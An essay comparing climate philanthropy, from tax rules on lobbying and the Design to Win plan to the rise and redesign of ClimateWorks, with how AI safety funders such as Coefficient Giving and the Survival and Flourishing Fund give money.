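# What AI safety funders can learn from the history of climate philanthropy

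## Foundations, carbon caps and AI safety money: the background

Climate philanthropy is private giving, mostly by foundations, that aims to slow global warming. In the United States it was a small specialty in the early 1990s. By the late 2000s several large foundations had paid for a shared plan, set up a new organisation to carry it out and backed a national limit on carbon emissions. The House passed a bill with such a limit in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and the effort collapsed in 2010. Critics have since blamed the funders' central planning, their reliance on Washington insiders and their habit of giving most of the money to a few groups.

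AI safety philanthropy, which funds work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, is younger than climate philanthropy. A handful of funders supply most of the money. They now face some of the same complaints as climate funders, which is why the climate record is relevant. Tax law comes first because it determines what a foundation may fund.

### What a foundation may pay for

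Most American charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which exempts them from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The IRS, the US tax agency, divides these charities into two classes. A public charity usually raises money from many sources, such as the general public, government agencies and companies. A private foundation typically has one major source, a family or a corporation, and mainly makes grants instead of running programmes. Most of the big climate funders are private foundations, and the environmental groups and think tanks they support are mostly public charities. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* explains that foundations face stricter rules because they usually answer to a family or a small group and are less open to public scrutiny.

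The rules that matter here concern lobbying, which has a narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a legal guide for Congress, explains that it covers attempts to influence legislation. Contacting legislators about a bill is direct lobbying, and appealing to the public about one is grassroots lobbying. Pressing a regulator to tighten a pollution rule is generally not lobbying, since a regulator is not a legislature. Testimony that a legislative committee has officially requested is generally not lobbying either.

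Research can also be permitted, even when it calls for a new law, if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view. The IRS gives the example of two imaginary foundations that study pesticides. One fails the test because it collects only evidence of danger and favours bans pending in several states. The other concludes that prompt regulation is needed, but it passes because it also publishes the costs and benefits of using pesticides and of giving them up.

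A private foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the expenditure in time. In practice this works much like a ban. Public charities may lobby, but by default lobbying can form "no substantial part" of what they do. This test has no fixed threshold, though Chung cites cases in which courts accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending. A public charity other than a church can instead opt for numerical limits. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lists the limit as 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its mission, plus a falling share of further spending, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A group that spends $2 million a year could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, while one that spends $100 million could spend $1 million, or 1%. Only a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying.

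A foundation may still support a charity that lobbies, but the rules depend on the type of grant. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a grant for a charity's work as a whole generally escapes the tax if the foundation does not earmark it for lobbying, even if the charity later spends the money that way. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation's grants to a project in a given year cannot exceed the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity plans a $1 million project that includes $200,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $800,000, and the charity must find the rest elsewhere. A foundation that funds closely specified projects therefore leaves its grantees less money for lobbying than one that gives unrestricted grants.

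Social welfare organisations, which fall under section 501(c)(4), are free of most of these limits. The IRS confirms that they may lobby as their sole activity. They may also take part in election campaigns, provided that this is not their main activity, whereas a 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates at all. However, gifts to a 501(c)(4) are generally not deductible. A private foundation can make a grant to one, but it must oversee how the group uses the money, and the tax on lobbying still applies. Money for a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying therefore has to come mainly from other donors, such as members or rich individuals who can do without the deduction.

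Many causes have both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) organisation. In 1983, the Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by 501(c)(3)s against a group that wanted both tax-deductible gifts and unlimited lobbying. The Court reasoned that the group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and do its other work through a separate 501(c)(3).

### How cap-and-trade works

Climate funders hoped for a cap-and-trade law, which limits total emissions, issues permits up to the limit and lets firms buy and sell them.

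Suppose two power companies, A and B, each emit 100 tons of carbon dioxide a year, and a new law limits their combined emissions to 160 tons. The government gives each company 80 permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. A can cut emissions for $10 a ton by running some old plants less, while B's cuts cost $50 a ton. Without trading, each company must cut 20 tons, which costs A $200 and B $1,000.

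If A and B can trade permits, A can cut 40 tons for $400 and sell its 20 spare permits to B for, say, $30 each. A receives $600, so it ends up $200 ahead instead of $200 behind. B pays $600 instead of spending $1,000 on cuts. Any price between $10 and $50 leaves both better off than they were without trading, and the price only determines how they split the saving. Emissions are 160 tons either way, but the cuts cost $400 in total instead of $1,200.

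Economists like this because the companies find out by trading which of them can cut cheaply, so the government does not need to know. A carbon tax would also push A to cut before B, but it fixes the price of emitting and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse.

Permits are worth money, which creates a political problem. At $30 each, the 160 permits in the example are worth $4,800, twelve times the cost of the cuts. The government can give that value to companies by handing out the permits free, or it can auction them and send the money to the treasury for Congress to spend. A national scheme involves far larger sums, so legislators drafting a bill have a great deal to bargain with.

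### The climate funders

Five names recur in the climate story.

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, both in California, grew from the fortunes of the two founders of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. The McKnight Foundation, in Minnesota, grew from the wealth of an early head of the manufacturer 3M. The Oak Foundation, in Geneva, draws on money from a chain of duty-free shops. The Energy Foundation, in San Francisco, is instead a regranting intermediary, which takes large sums from several funders and decides which groups receive them.

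In outline, events ran as follows.

- **1991.** The Pew Charitable Trusts, the MacArthur Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation set up the Energy Foundation, so that specialists could choose energy grants on behalf of several donors.
- **2007.** Six foundations, Hewlett, Packard, Oak and the Energy Foundation among them, bring out *Design to Win*, a plan for philanthropy to help keep warming below two degrees Celsius.
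- **2008.** Hewlett, Packard and McKnight launch the ClimateWorks Foundation to carry out the plan. They commit more than $1.1 billion over the coming years, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. Hewlett's share, $500 million, is the largest single grant in its history.
- **June 2009.** The House passes a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212.
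- **July 2010.** Democratic leaders in the Senate give up on passing a version of their own, for want of votes.

ClimateWorks was a regranter too. It gave money to regional foundations around the world, which funded work in their own countries, so a dollar from Hewlett could go through two sets of grantmakers before anyone spent it on climate policy. ClimateWorks also paid for networks of experts to advise the regional foundations on matters such as building codes and vehicle standards.

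### What AI safety money buys, and who gives it

AI safety grants pay for roughly four kinds of work, though a single organisation often does more than one. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems reliable and controllable, or measure what those systems can do. Policy researchers study which rules and institutions governments should adopt. Advocates try to get a particular policy adopted. Training brings new people into the field through courses and fellowships.

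80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives examples of most of these. It is a career guide from an advice charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, described below. Grants support METR, a research group known for its chart of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. They supported the campaign that stopped a proposed moratorium on AI regulation by US states. They also pay for the MATS fellowship, which trains researchers, and for BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, fits more than one category. It began with research and was considering a fellowship in practical policy skills when a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving urged it to go ahead and made a grant for the fellowship.

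AI safety funders face the same tax rules as climate funders. A balanced report on how to regulate AI companies can count as research, while a campaign urging senators to pass a particular bill is lobbying. Private foundations can freely fund technical work, training and most policy research, but the rules limit their funding of advocacy aimed at a legislature.

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field, with over $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and Tuna chairs it. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.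 Its staff mostly look for projects to fund rather than wait for applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, so it has worked more like the staff of one large foundation than like ClimateWorks, which answered to several. That is beginning to change. When it announced its new name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, across all its causes, and more than twice as much so far in 2025. It also turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. If more of them do, it will become more like a regranting intermediary.

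The Survival and Flourishing Fund, founded in 2019, distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. Panels of outside evaluators, called recommenders, advise him on grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, in three separate tracks: main, fairness and freedom. Using panels brings in more judges than a foundation's own staff would supply, but no additional donors.

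Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to help wealthy people plan their giving. It also runs its own funds, but most of the money it influences comes from donors it advises. Coefficient Giving gave it early support, so counting the two as fully independent funders would overstate how many separate sources of judgement the field has.

Smaller funds supplement these three. Since 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund has given just under $35 million in small grants to individuals and new projects. It is now closing, and EA Funds, which housed it, has opened a Transformative AI Fund for similar early-stage work. Packard, one of the old climate funders, is among the backers of the AI Safety Fund, along with Tallinn and four AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That fund supports research, dates from late 2023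 and has a little over $10 million.

### A meeting in April 2013

The two worlds had met long before that. On 19 April 2013, less than three years after the Senate effort collapsed, Hewlett's president, Larry Kramer, and three members of its environment staff briefed two visitors on climate grantmaking: Cari Tuna, for Good Ventures, and Alexander Berger, then a senior research analyst at GiveWell and later chief executive of Open Philanthropy. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation about climate change at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2013), record the main points that the Hewlett staff made.

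Hewlett had a large commitment to climate work and few programme officers, so it gave money to the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks and let them pick the grantees. It was comfortable giving them general support because it thought their goals were close enough to its own. The staff thought Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive climate law, and said in the briefing that funders were now supporting work in the states, abroad and with federal regulators. Over the previous five to seven years, funders had also begun to support groups outside the environmental movement, including ranchers, farmers, religious organisations and public health groups. The staff estimated the emissions that advocacy had helped avert, but said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to Hewlett.

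Tuna and Berger thus heard about regranting, and about work after a failed bill, from people who had funded both. The notes record what the Hewlett staff said, but they are not evidence that the conversation shaped any AI grant. They don't mention AI, and Coefficient Giving dates the start of its AI safety funding to 2015.

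## Strategic philanthropy: how the Design to Win plan was made

The foundations behind *Design to Win* practised strategic philanthropy, in which the funder sets the goal, plans how to reach it and chooses grantees to carry out each part of the plan. In responsive grantmaking, the foundation leaves the planning to applicants. It announces an interest in, say, clean air, invites proposals and funds the ones it likes best.

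Hewlett's work on construction equipment is a small example of strategic philanthropy. The foundation wanted to cut pollution from heavy machinery, but no existing group had that as a major goal or could have managed it alone. So Hewlett made separate grants to organisations with expertise in technology, health and federal regulation, and the effort persuaded the industries and the Environmental Protection Agency to act. In *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents* (2015), Paul Brest, a former president of Hewlett, compares the funder's job in such cases to that of a general contractor who hires carpenters, electricians and plumbers.

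Funders can give general support, which the grantee may spend on any of its work, under either approach, but a detailed plan makes this harder. A donor who wants to protect the environment can give unrestricted grants to many groups. If the donor thinks success depends on the greater sage-grouse, a bird of the American West, few groups will share that focus, and most grants will have to be for specific projects. In its climate work, Hewlett dealt with this by giving general support to organisations that shared its goals and made grants to other groups.

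After nine years of making grants in this style, Ruth Levine complained in *Friday Notes, May 31, 2024* that people use "strategic philanthropy" too broadly for the term to be useful. Brest's own definition is broad. It requires clear goals, evidence-based strategies and monitoring, but lets grantees devise the strategy. Few critics object to clear goals, but they dislike funders designing the strategy themselves, which *Design to Win* did to a large extent.

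### From two degrees to 11 gigatons

California Environmental Associates, a consulting firm in San Francisco, wrote *Design to Win* (2007) for the six foundations. The consultants took advice from more than 150 experts in over a dozen countries and used existing models to estimate what each possible measure would cost and how much it would reduce emissions.

The consultants started from a limit of two degrees Celsius of warming, which many experts regarded as a threshold beyond which the risk of calamity rises. They reasoned that staying below it meant keeping greenhouse gases in the air to the equivalent of no more than about 450 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. The level had been 280 ppm before industrialisation, stood at about 430 in 2007 and was heading for 550 by 2040. Annual emissions were on course to reach roughly 60 billion tons in 2030, and the target required them to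 be at least 30 billion tons lower. Known technologies could cut about 25 billion tons of that at under $100 a ton. The consultants marked the other 5 billion as unknown.

Philanthropy could not work on all of this, so they narrowed the list with three filters.

The most important consideration was lock-in. A coal plant runs for more than 50 years, and China was building the equivalent of two large ones every week, so a plant not stopped in 2007 would still be emitting in the 2050s. For the same reason, Design to Win put new buildings ahead of old ones and protecting standing forests ahead of replanting.

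The consultants also filtered measures by cost, focusing on those at either end of the range. Some measures would already save money but were not being adopted, often because a developer would pay for the insulation while the occupants got the lower bills. Philanthropy could help by promoting building codes. Other measures, such as capturing a coal plant's carbon dioxide and storing it underground, were too expensive, and philanthropy could help bring the price down. The consultants set aside many efficiency measures that fell in between, because they expected these to pay for themselves once governments put a price on carbon.

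Finally, the consultants chose which regions to focus on. Nearly half of the possible emissions reductions were in the United States, the European Union, China and India, so they concentrated on those four and added the Amazon, the Congo and Indonesia for forests.

The remaining cuts came to about 11 Gt a year in 2030, roughly a third of the total required, spread over power, industry, buildings, transport and forestry. Carbon policy applied to all five sectors. The consultants left out adaptation to a warmer climate, though they urged foundations not to neglect it. They said the world would need nuclear power, but called it polarising and gave it no budget line.

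Design to Win was a serious analysis that depended on a common unit. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a Chinese boiler or a Brazilian forest, so the consultants could put very different projects on one list. AI safety funders cannot do this because they have no such measure.

### The budget

Interviews with officials at 28 foundations suggested that philanthropy was spending about $210 million a year on climate change. The consultants estimated that their priorities would need $525 million to $660 million a year. Their budget has 14 lines, which add up by area as follows.

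| Area | Cut in annual emissions by 2030 (Gt) | Money needed per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.9 | 75–100 |
| Industry | 1.8 | 130–150 |
| Buildings | 2.3 | 120–140 |
| Transport | 1.6 | 100–130 |
| Forestry | 2.0 | 10–20 |
| Carbon policy: US and global law | no figure | 60–70 |
| Carbon policy: groundwork, such as emissions baselines | no figure | 20–30 |
| Carbon policy: research funding and cooperation | no figure | 10–20 |
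| **Total** | **about 11** | **525–660** |

It is not quite clear whether this was meant to replace the existing $210 million or add to it. The consultants wrote of about $600 million in "additional" funding, but in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, a review of the foundations' climate grants, Nisbet (2018) reads the plan as a call to triple the total.

The consultants based each field's funding on current spending and on what experts told them about the capacity the field lacked, rather than on tonnages. This method is reasonable but much looser than the one behind the emissions figures. Under the plan, forestry would get $5 million to $10 million for each gigaton, and transport more than $60 million.

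The consultants called carbon policy essential, but its three budget lines total $90 million to $120 million, less than a fifth of the whole, and have no estimate of the tons of emissions they would cut. A funder could therefore use the table to compare motors with building codes, but not to compare either with a campaign for a national carbon cap.

### Tons per dollar

To show what grants could achieve, the consultants listed seven past successes and gave each a "philanthropic return". One was the development of national appliance standards in the United States, which oblige manufacturers to meet a minimum level of efficiency. Foundations had put in $12 million over the years, and the consultants expected the standards to cut emissions by 330 million tons by 2030:

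330 million tons ÷ $12 million = 27.5, or about 28 tons per dollar.

That is less than four cents a ton. But the sum credits the grants with the entire reduction, as though there would have been no standards without them. Legislators, officials and manufacturers had a hand in the result too, and some of the standards might have come anyway. If the grants deserve a tenth of the credit, the same $12 million bought 33 million tons:

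33 million tons ÷ $12 million = 2.75 tons per dollar.

At 36 cents a ton this is still very cheap, so the grants look worthwhile either way. But the ranking may change. The list puts the fight against new coal plants in the United States at 17 tons per dollar, which is well below appliance standards if the grants get full credit for those standards, but well above them if the grants get a tenth. To know which is the better buy, a funder needs to know what share of the credit the grants deserve in each case, and the consultants did not estimate any shares.

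Even the spending is uncertain. For China's first car efficiency standards, the consultants gave a return of 314 tons per dollar on about $1 million in one place and 97 tons per dollar on $2.5 million in another. The figures in the list drew on input from the Energy Foundation, which had sponsored the report and ran its own programme in China.

These were all successes. If three other campaigns of the same size won nothing for every one that won appliance standards, the average return would be about 7 tons per dollar instead of 28, even if the winning campaign gets full credit for the standards. A funder choosing the next grant needs that average, because nobody knows in advance which campaign will succeed.

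### The political forecast

The consultants wrote that a carbon price in the United States and the European Union was no longer a matter of "if" but of "when" and "how". The European Union already had a carbon market, so the bolder forecast was the one for the United States. There was evidence for it in 2007, when Congress was considering several climate bills, the Group of Eight had just set a goal of halving world emissions by 2050, and energy companies and carmakers that had once been sceptical were trying to cut their emissions.

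The consultants warned that a poorly designed carbon policy could be "the worst lock-in of all", and wanted strict caps without escape clauses. They therefore advised foundations to help draft model policies, pay for analysis of the bills, explain the choices to voters, journalists and legislators, and build broad coalitions for energy reform.

Most of this is sensible advice for improving a law that is going to pass, but it is much less useful if the law might fail. The consultants mentioned carmakers' opposition to mileage standards and expected a hard fight over coal, but they did not discuss who would organise against a national cap, how much those opponents could spend or which senators would provide the votes to pass it. They did consider political odds in China and India, where they dropped the idea of caps as too hard to win, but they did not apply the same scrutiny to Washington.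 The Senate gave up on the bill three years later.

### The case for planning

*Money Well Spent*, a guide for donors by Brest and Hal Harvey first published in 2008, is the fullest defence of this way of working. Harvey directed Hewlett's environment programme and sat on the steering committee for *Design to Win*. He and Brest leave the choice of goals to the donor and write about how to achieve them. They compare the book to a car repair manual, which works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car.

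Brest and Harvey also assume that money is limited and that donors waste a great deal of it. They estimate that hundreds of millions of dollars go to organisations that achieve nothing. If they are right, donors who check the evidence before giving should do better than those who do not.

A donor should also consider expected return, by weighing the benefit of success, multiplied by its probability, against the cost. A grant that will probably fail can therefore still be a good one. Brest describes a 2014 conference at which James Wilsdon, a professor at the University of Sussex, called it shocking to spend half a billion dollars on climate strategies with "at best a 5-10 percent chance of success". Brest thought this missed the point, and the arithmetic supports him. At a 5% chance of success, spending $500 million breaks even if success is worth $10 billion, and a law or treaty that cut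 emissions across whole economies could be worth far more.

But to be worth making, the grant has to beat other uses of the money, not just break even. By the consultants' own figures, Chinese efficiency standards had been returning up to 507 tons per dollar.

Another problem with this defence is that Brest told the conference he had believed the chance of success was very low, whereas the report his foundation sponsored assumed that the United States would eventually adopt a carbon price. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Brest was talking about the Copenhagen climate summit as well as Congress, and the report carried a disclaimer that its views were not necessarily those of the funders. But the only record of his estimate dates from after the bill had failed, and the two beliefs call for different spending. A funder who expects a law to pass would pay for good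 drafting, while one who gives it one chance in ten would pay to raise the odds and set money aside in case it fails.

Brest and Harvey also believe that a written strategy makes success more likely. Brest compares it to a flight plan, which shows the donor when the work has gone off course. He admits that an experiment to test this would be hard to design, and that the case ultimately rests on the belief that deliberate, systematic effort works better than giving on impulse. That is plausible, but it is a reason for someone to plan, not necessarily the funder.

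That also requires assuming that the funder sometimes knows best. Brest claims only that a foundation with expert staff may see more of a field than any one grantee, and that some jobs, like the one on construction equipment, need several organisations that would not have come together on their own. He adds that the grantee often knows more about conditions on the ground, and that nobody can say in advance which of them is the better strategist.

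Mark Kramer, a consultant to foundations, replied to Brest in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders should choose the goals and strategies that their own staff, history and relationships equip them to pursue, rather than seek the highest expected value. *Design to Win* considered the strengths of philanthropy in general, such as patience and a tolerance for risk, but its priorities were for the whole field, and Packard and Oak could not tell from them which ones each foundation was equipped to take on.

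### The case for spreading bets

Some of the sharpest criticism of funder-designed strategy came from two former Hewlett programme officers, Kristi Kimball and Malka Kopell. In *Letting Go* (2011), they argue that social systems are too complex for a foundation to control. They object in particular to foundations' habits of designing solutions for grantees and backing only one route to a goal.

Kimball and Kopell's example of the first is a training project for the staff of California's legislature. Hewlett came up with the idea in 2004 and recruited a university research centre to run it. The sessions failed to hold the staff's interest, and Republicans eventually refused to come. In 2006 Hewlett funded a new version, proposed by a group of consultants, in which a committee of legislative staff chose the topics. It still had strong support from both parties five years later. Kimball and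 Kopell conclude that the people who carry out a project should design it. The case fits that conclusion, but the second team also knew the legislative staff better and could learn from the first team's mistakes, which may also explain its success.

Their example of the second habit is closer to the climate story. From 2001 Hewlett tried to raise achievement in California's schools through state policy alone. By 2007 the research was complete, and the governor promised that 2008 would be the year of education. Then the state ran into a budget crisis, the hoped-for school finance reform did not happen, and Hewlett had no other strategy for reaching its goal. Kimball and Kopell recommend that funders diversify their portfolios, give more general support, and be "tight on goals and loose on means".

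Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a policy analyst, reach a similar conclusion in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011). They point out that advocates face opponents who learn, so a tactic such as flooding Congress with phone calls stops working once everyone uses it. A cause can also go nowhere for decades and then advance within months, and an early win can alarm the other side or let politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem. A plan with neat milestones is therefore "at best" a loose guide. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to practise spread betting, which means backing a wide range of organisations, strategies and even issues, accepting that most will fail, and judging the portfolio as a whole.

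They use cap-and-trade as an example but do not claim that its defeat proves planning failed. They thought the climate campaign was much like the one for health care reform, which Congress passed in 2010, and they suggest that the different outcomes may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, neither the Senate's failure to act on climate nor the passage of health reform is strong evidence about whose strategy was better. Nisbet counts both articles among the critiques of *Design to Win* after the bill's defeat, but Kimball and Kopell drew their evidence from education and do not discuss climate grants.

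Whether a funder should spread its money across several campaigns depends on how independent they are, how much each success is worth, and how much money each campaign needs. A funder with $100 million might put it all into one campaign with a 30% chance of success, or split it equally among five campaigns with a 10% chance each. If the five succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Splitting is then better, provided that one success is enough and any of the five would be worth as much as the large campaign. If all five depend on the same Senate vote, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds is then close to 10%. And if a campaign needs at least $50 million to have any effect, splitting the money five ways achieves nothing.

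Many of the budget lines in *Design to Win* were connected, although the plan looks well spread by this standard, with 14 lines across five sectors and several continents. The forestry work, worth 2 Gt, relied on carbon markets to pay people to leave trees standing. The consultants called carbon caps essential for steel mills, cement plants and other large emitters, which accounted for another 1.2 Gt, and they expected a carbon price to help make carbon capture affordable, for 1.3 Gt more. So about 4.5 of the 11 Gt depended to some degree on carbon caps or prices, as did the mid-priced efficiency measures the consultants had set aside. The rest, such as building codes and car standards, could go ahead without a carbon price, but it too depended largely on persuading governments to adopt new rules.

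The planners accepted much of the criticism. Brest quotes Teles and Schmitt at length and agrees that advocacy funders should look for groups that can adapt, instead of holding them to a fixed sequence of steps. He still thinks planning is worthwhile, and cites Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. When nobody yet knows how to define a problem, he recommends that funders try several approaches on a small scale and settle on a strategy as they learn. Kania, Kramer and Russell went further in *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World* (2014), urging funders to replace "predictive" strategy with an "emergent" kind better suited to complex problems.

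Brest's best example of patient planning is the legal campaign against school segregation. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund first won cases about graduate and professional schools, to get the Supreme Court used to the idea of desegregation before it ruled on schools for children. The lawyers turned down pleas for faster action, and their campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. This is strong evidence that a long-term strategy can work in a hostile environment. But the lawyers devised the strategy, while the foundations recognised a good strategist and paid for the work.

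By 2018 the planners were making a similar point themselves. In *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities*, Brest and Harvey describe CLASP, which helps governments write efficiency standards for appliances. *Design to Win* had held up this kind of work as a success. CLASP would do the most good by focusing on the products that use the most energy in the largest countries that welcome its help. Instead it had some 50 separate projects, because each foundation wanted a particular country, product or timetable, and its chief executive saw it miss important opportunities. Brest and Harvey still want a foundation to have a strategy, but they think it should first consult widely and ask 10 or 20 of the smartest people it has met to criticise a draft. If a grantee's strategy matches the foundation's, they advise a large general support grant lasting several years.

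## Central coordination: the first years of ClimateWorks

CLASP, the appliance-standards group, ended up with about 50 projects because each of its donors chose separately what to fund. The usual remedy is central coordination, in which funders let a shared body influence where their money goes. The term covers arrangements with very different requirements for donors.

Suppose ten foundations all want to cut emissions from cement. They could share information about their grants, and might discover that three of them are paying for the same study. They could agree on priorities, such as Chinese factories, while each still chooses its own grantees. Or they could practise central regranting, which means giving their money to one intermediary and letting its staff choose the grantees.

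A foundation that only shares information keeps full control over its grants. If it agrees to common priorities, it loses some freedom over what to fund, and if it gives its money to a regranter, the regranter chooses the grants. Research by the consulting group Bridgespan, described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that collaborations in which donors give up sole control are rare.

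ClimateWorks started as a central regranter on a scale unprecedented in climate philanthropy. Within a few years it had become closer to an information service.

### A grid of 30 squares

Hewlett promised its $500 million as $100 million a year for five years, according to Susan Drake Swift's article for Independent Sector, a membership body for American charities and foundations. With the money from Packard and McKnight, the pledges roughly doubled what philanthropy was spending each year to limit warming. That still fell well short of the *Design to Win* budget, and the founders counted on other donors to help fill the gap. Hal Harvey left Hewlett to become chief executive of ClimateWorks.

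ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mainly to turn *Design to Win* into a strategy for cutting emissions as far as possible by 2030, according to *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020). Foundations had spent little more than a quarter of that to win American appliance standards, by the figures in *Design to Win*.

The strategy divided the work by six regions and the five sectors of *Design to Win*, making a grid of 30 squares. The planners estimated how much emissions could fall in each square. Harvey sketched a simplified version for the staff, and the plan became known as the "Sudoku". He told the New York Times, as quoted by the Hewlett Foundation, "Everything is ranked by magnitude, location, and sector."

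In Chinese industry, ClimateWorks made grants to the China Sustainable Energy Program, which helped cement factories adopt production methods that release less carbon dioxide. If the estimates of how much each grant area could cut emissions were right, a planner could compare Chinese industry with European buildings or Indian power stations and move money to wherever it would prevent the most emissions. A foundation acting alone would struggle to do this because it would lack the data and would not be free to move other people's money.

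### The Peterson study

By the end of 2010 ClimateWorks had lost the two largest campaigns it had backed. It had spent $50 million on guidance for governments at the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, which ended without an agreement, and the Senate had dropped the cap-and-trade bill. Hewlett and Packard later commissioned Gayle Peterson, co-founder of the consultancy pfc Social Impact Advisors, to study ClimateWorks' first four years. She based the study on 65 interviews. The findings below come from her summary and from press reports of the study.

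In ClimateWorks' first years, nobody had settled who was in charge. Grantmakers told Peterson they wanted more control, while staff complained that grantmakers already had too much, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022). McKnight never got a seat on the board and stopped giving after four years. Its president, Kate Wolford, said the foundation had long experience of building diverse networks: "We kept offering to help, but nothing happened." In *Philanthropy's deliberate leaders*, Peterson also passes on Harvey's advice that anyone setting up a similar body should decide at the outset how much control the funders will keep.

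ClimateWorks also failed to attract the other donors it needed. Walter Hewlett, a former chair of the Hewlett Foundation's board, named this as one of the venture's risks, and Harvey came to think it was a mistake to treat fundraising as a measure of success. New donors had to support a plan that others had already written, which would help explain their reluctance. ClimateWorks also opened in the year of the financial crisis, which shrank many endowments. Interviews with insiders are a poor way to tell how much each factor mattered.

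Several staff members described ClimateWorks as a "Silicon Valley echo chamber" that was slow to take in criticism. Mark Burget, its former president and chief operating officer, recommended hiring people from outside one's own circle, including people with skills an organisation does not yet know it lacks.

Peterson was most critical of ClimateWorks' method. She wrote that the engineers and corporate consultants who designed the organisation had assumed governments wanted to stop climate change and needed only the right policies. The grid covered cement and cars, but not public opinion or the possibility that a political party would turn against the project. When opposition grew, the staff had no plan for it. One person she interviewed called the framework a "straitjacket" that kept ClimateWorks away from social movements. Walter Hewlett thought the organisation should have planned what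 to do if things went wrong.

Peterson also credited ClimateWorks with successes, though the press accounts give few details of them. The people she interviewed called it both "brilliant" and an "epic failure", and she concluded that each description was partly true. She was blunter in a 2020 interview, calling the first ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". *Amplifying Climate Philanthropy* (2020), the ClimateWorks Foundation's own history, points to the new groups the foundation started and the existing ones it expanded in its early years.

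That verdict is based largely on the defeats at Copenhagen and in the Senate, which a looser alliance of funders might well have suffered too. The quarrels over control and the failed fundraising are better evidence against the centralized design, because they concern what ClimateWorks could decide for itself.

### The redesign

Larry Kramer became Hewlett's president in 2012 and had to decide whether to keep funding ClimateWorks. He and the other backers kept it but changed its role. It would develop strategies and help funders coordinate, and the foundations would make more of their own grants.

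That November, about 20 people from the three founding foundations met at Hewlett. The meeting grew into the Funders Table, a regular gathering that by 2020 included roughly 20 institutions from the United States and Europe. ClimateWorks serves as its secretariat. The ClimateWorks Foundation's *Global Collaborations* describes the Funders Table as "not a decision-making body", where members compare notes and discuss how to support grantees. Charlotte Pera, who took over as chief executive in 2012, said the aim was for funders to learn and plan together without having to share the same vision.

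ClimateWorks also built a database of who was funding what, and where. In its own grantmaking, it looked for gaps, especially cross-border work that no national foundation would naturally take on. By 2020, 56% of its funding supported international work of this kind, compared with 12% for work in the United States.

ClimateWorks's accounts reflect its shift from passing on large grants toward analysis and advice. This work takes more people, and annual spending on staff was $10 million higher in 2019 than in 2012. Income fell from $170 million in 2012 to $54 million in 2015. ClimateWorks never stopped regranting, and it gave out $63 million in 2020.

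ClimateWorks lost influence under the new model. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, donors do not often adopt its recommendations, and many earmark the money they give it. A coordinating body that cannot direct funds can point out a neglected country or technology, but it cannot make anyone fund work on it.

For several years after the redesign, ClimateWorks and its supporters kept the old plan's aim of cutting emissions as far as possible by 2030. In 2017 a group of former Obama administration officials moved into philanthropy, including Jonathan Pershing, who took over Hewlett's environment programme. They asked instead what level emissions eventually had to reach, and the funders adopted the goal of net zero by 2050, meaning that the world would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emitted.

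The ranking of climate projects depends heavily on the target date. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air could do very little by 2030, so a ranking by tons saved before then puts them near the bottom, but they look far more important to someone planning for 2050. Kramer recalled that "all sorts of things suddenly popped up" which the funders had been ignoring. The funders had agreed on a measure, and they had all missed the same things. Central regranting cannot explain this, because by then ClimateWorks had long since given up most of its power over other foundations' money.

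### Did the network open up?

Kramer argues that ClimateWorks' capacity to reinvent itself is one of its great strengths. He says it began as the "800-pound gorilla in the field" and then gave up that position to do whatever would help most, and he doubts that any other organisation in philanthropy has been as nimble. He is not a neutral judge, since he joined its board in 2013 while running one of its main funders. But few organisations volunteer to handle less money, and Peterson, who had severely criticised the first version of ClimateWorks, also praised its courage to learn.

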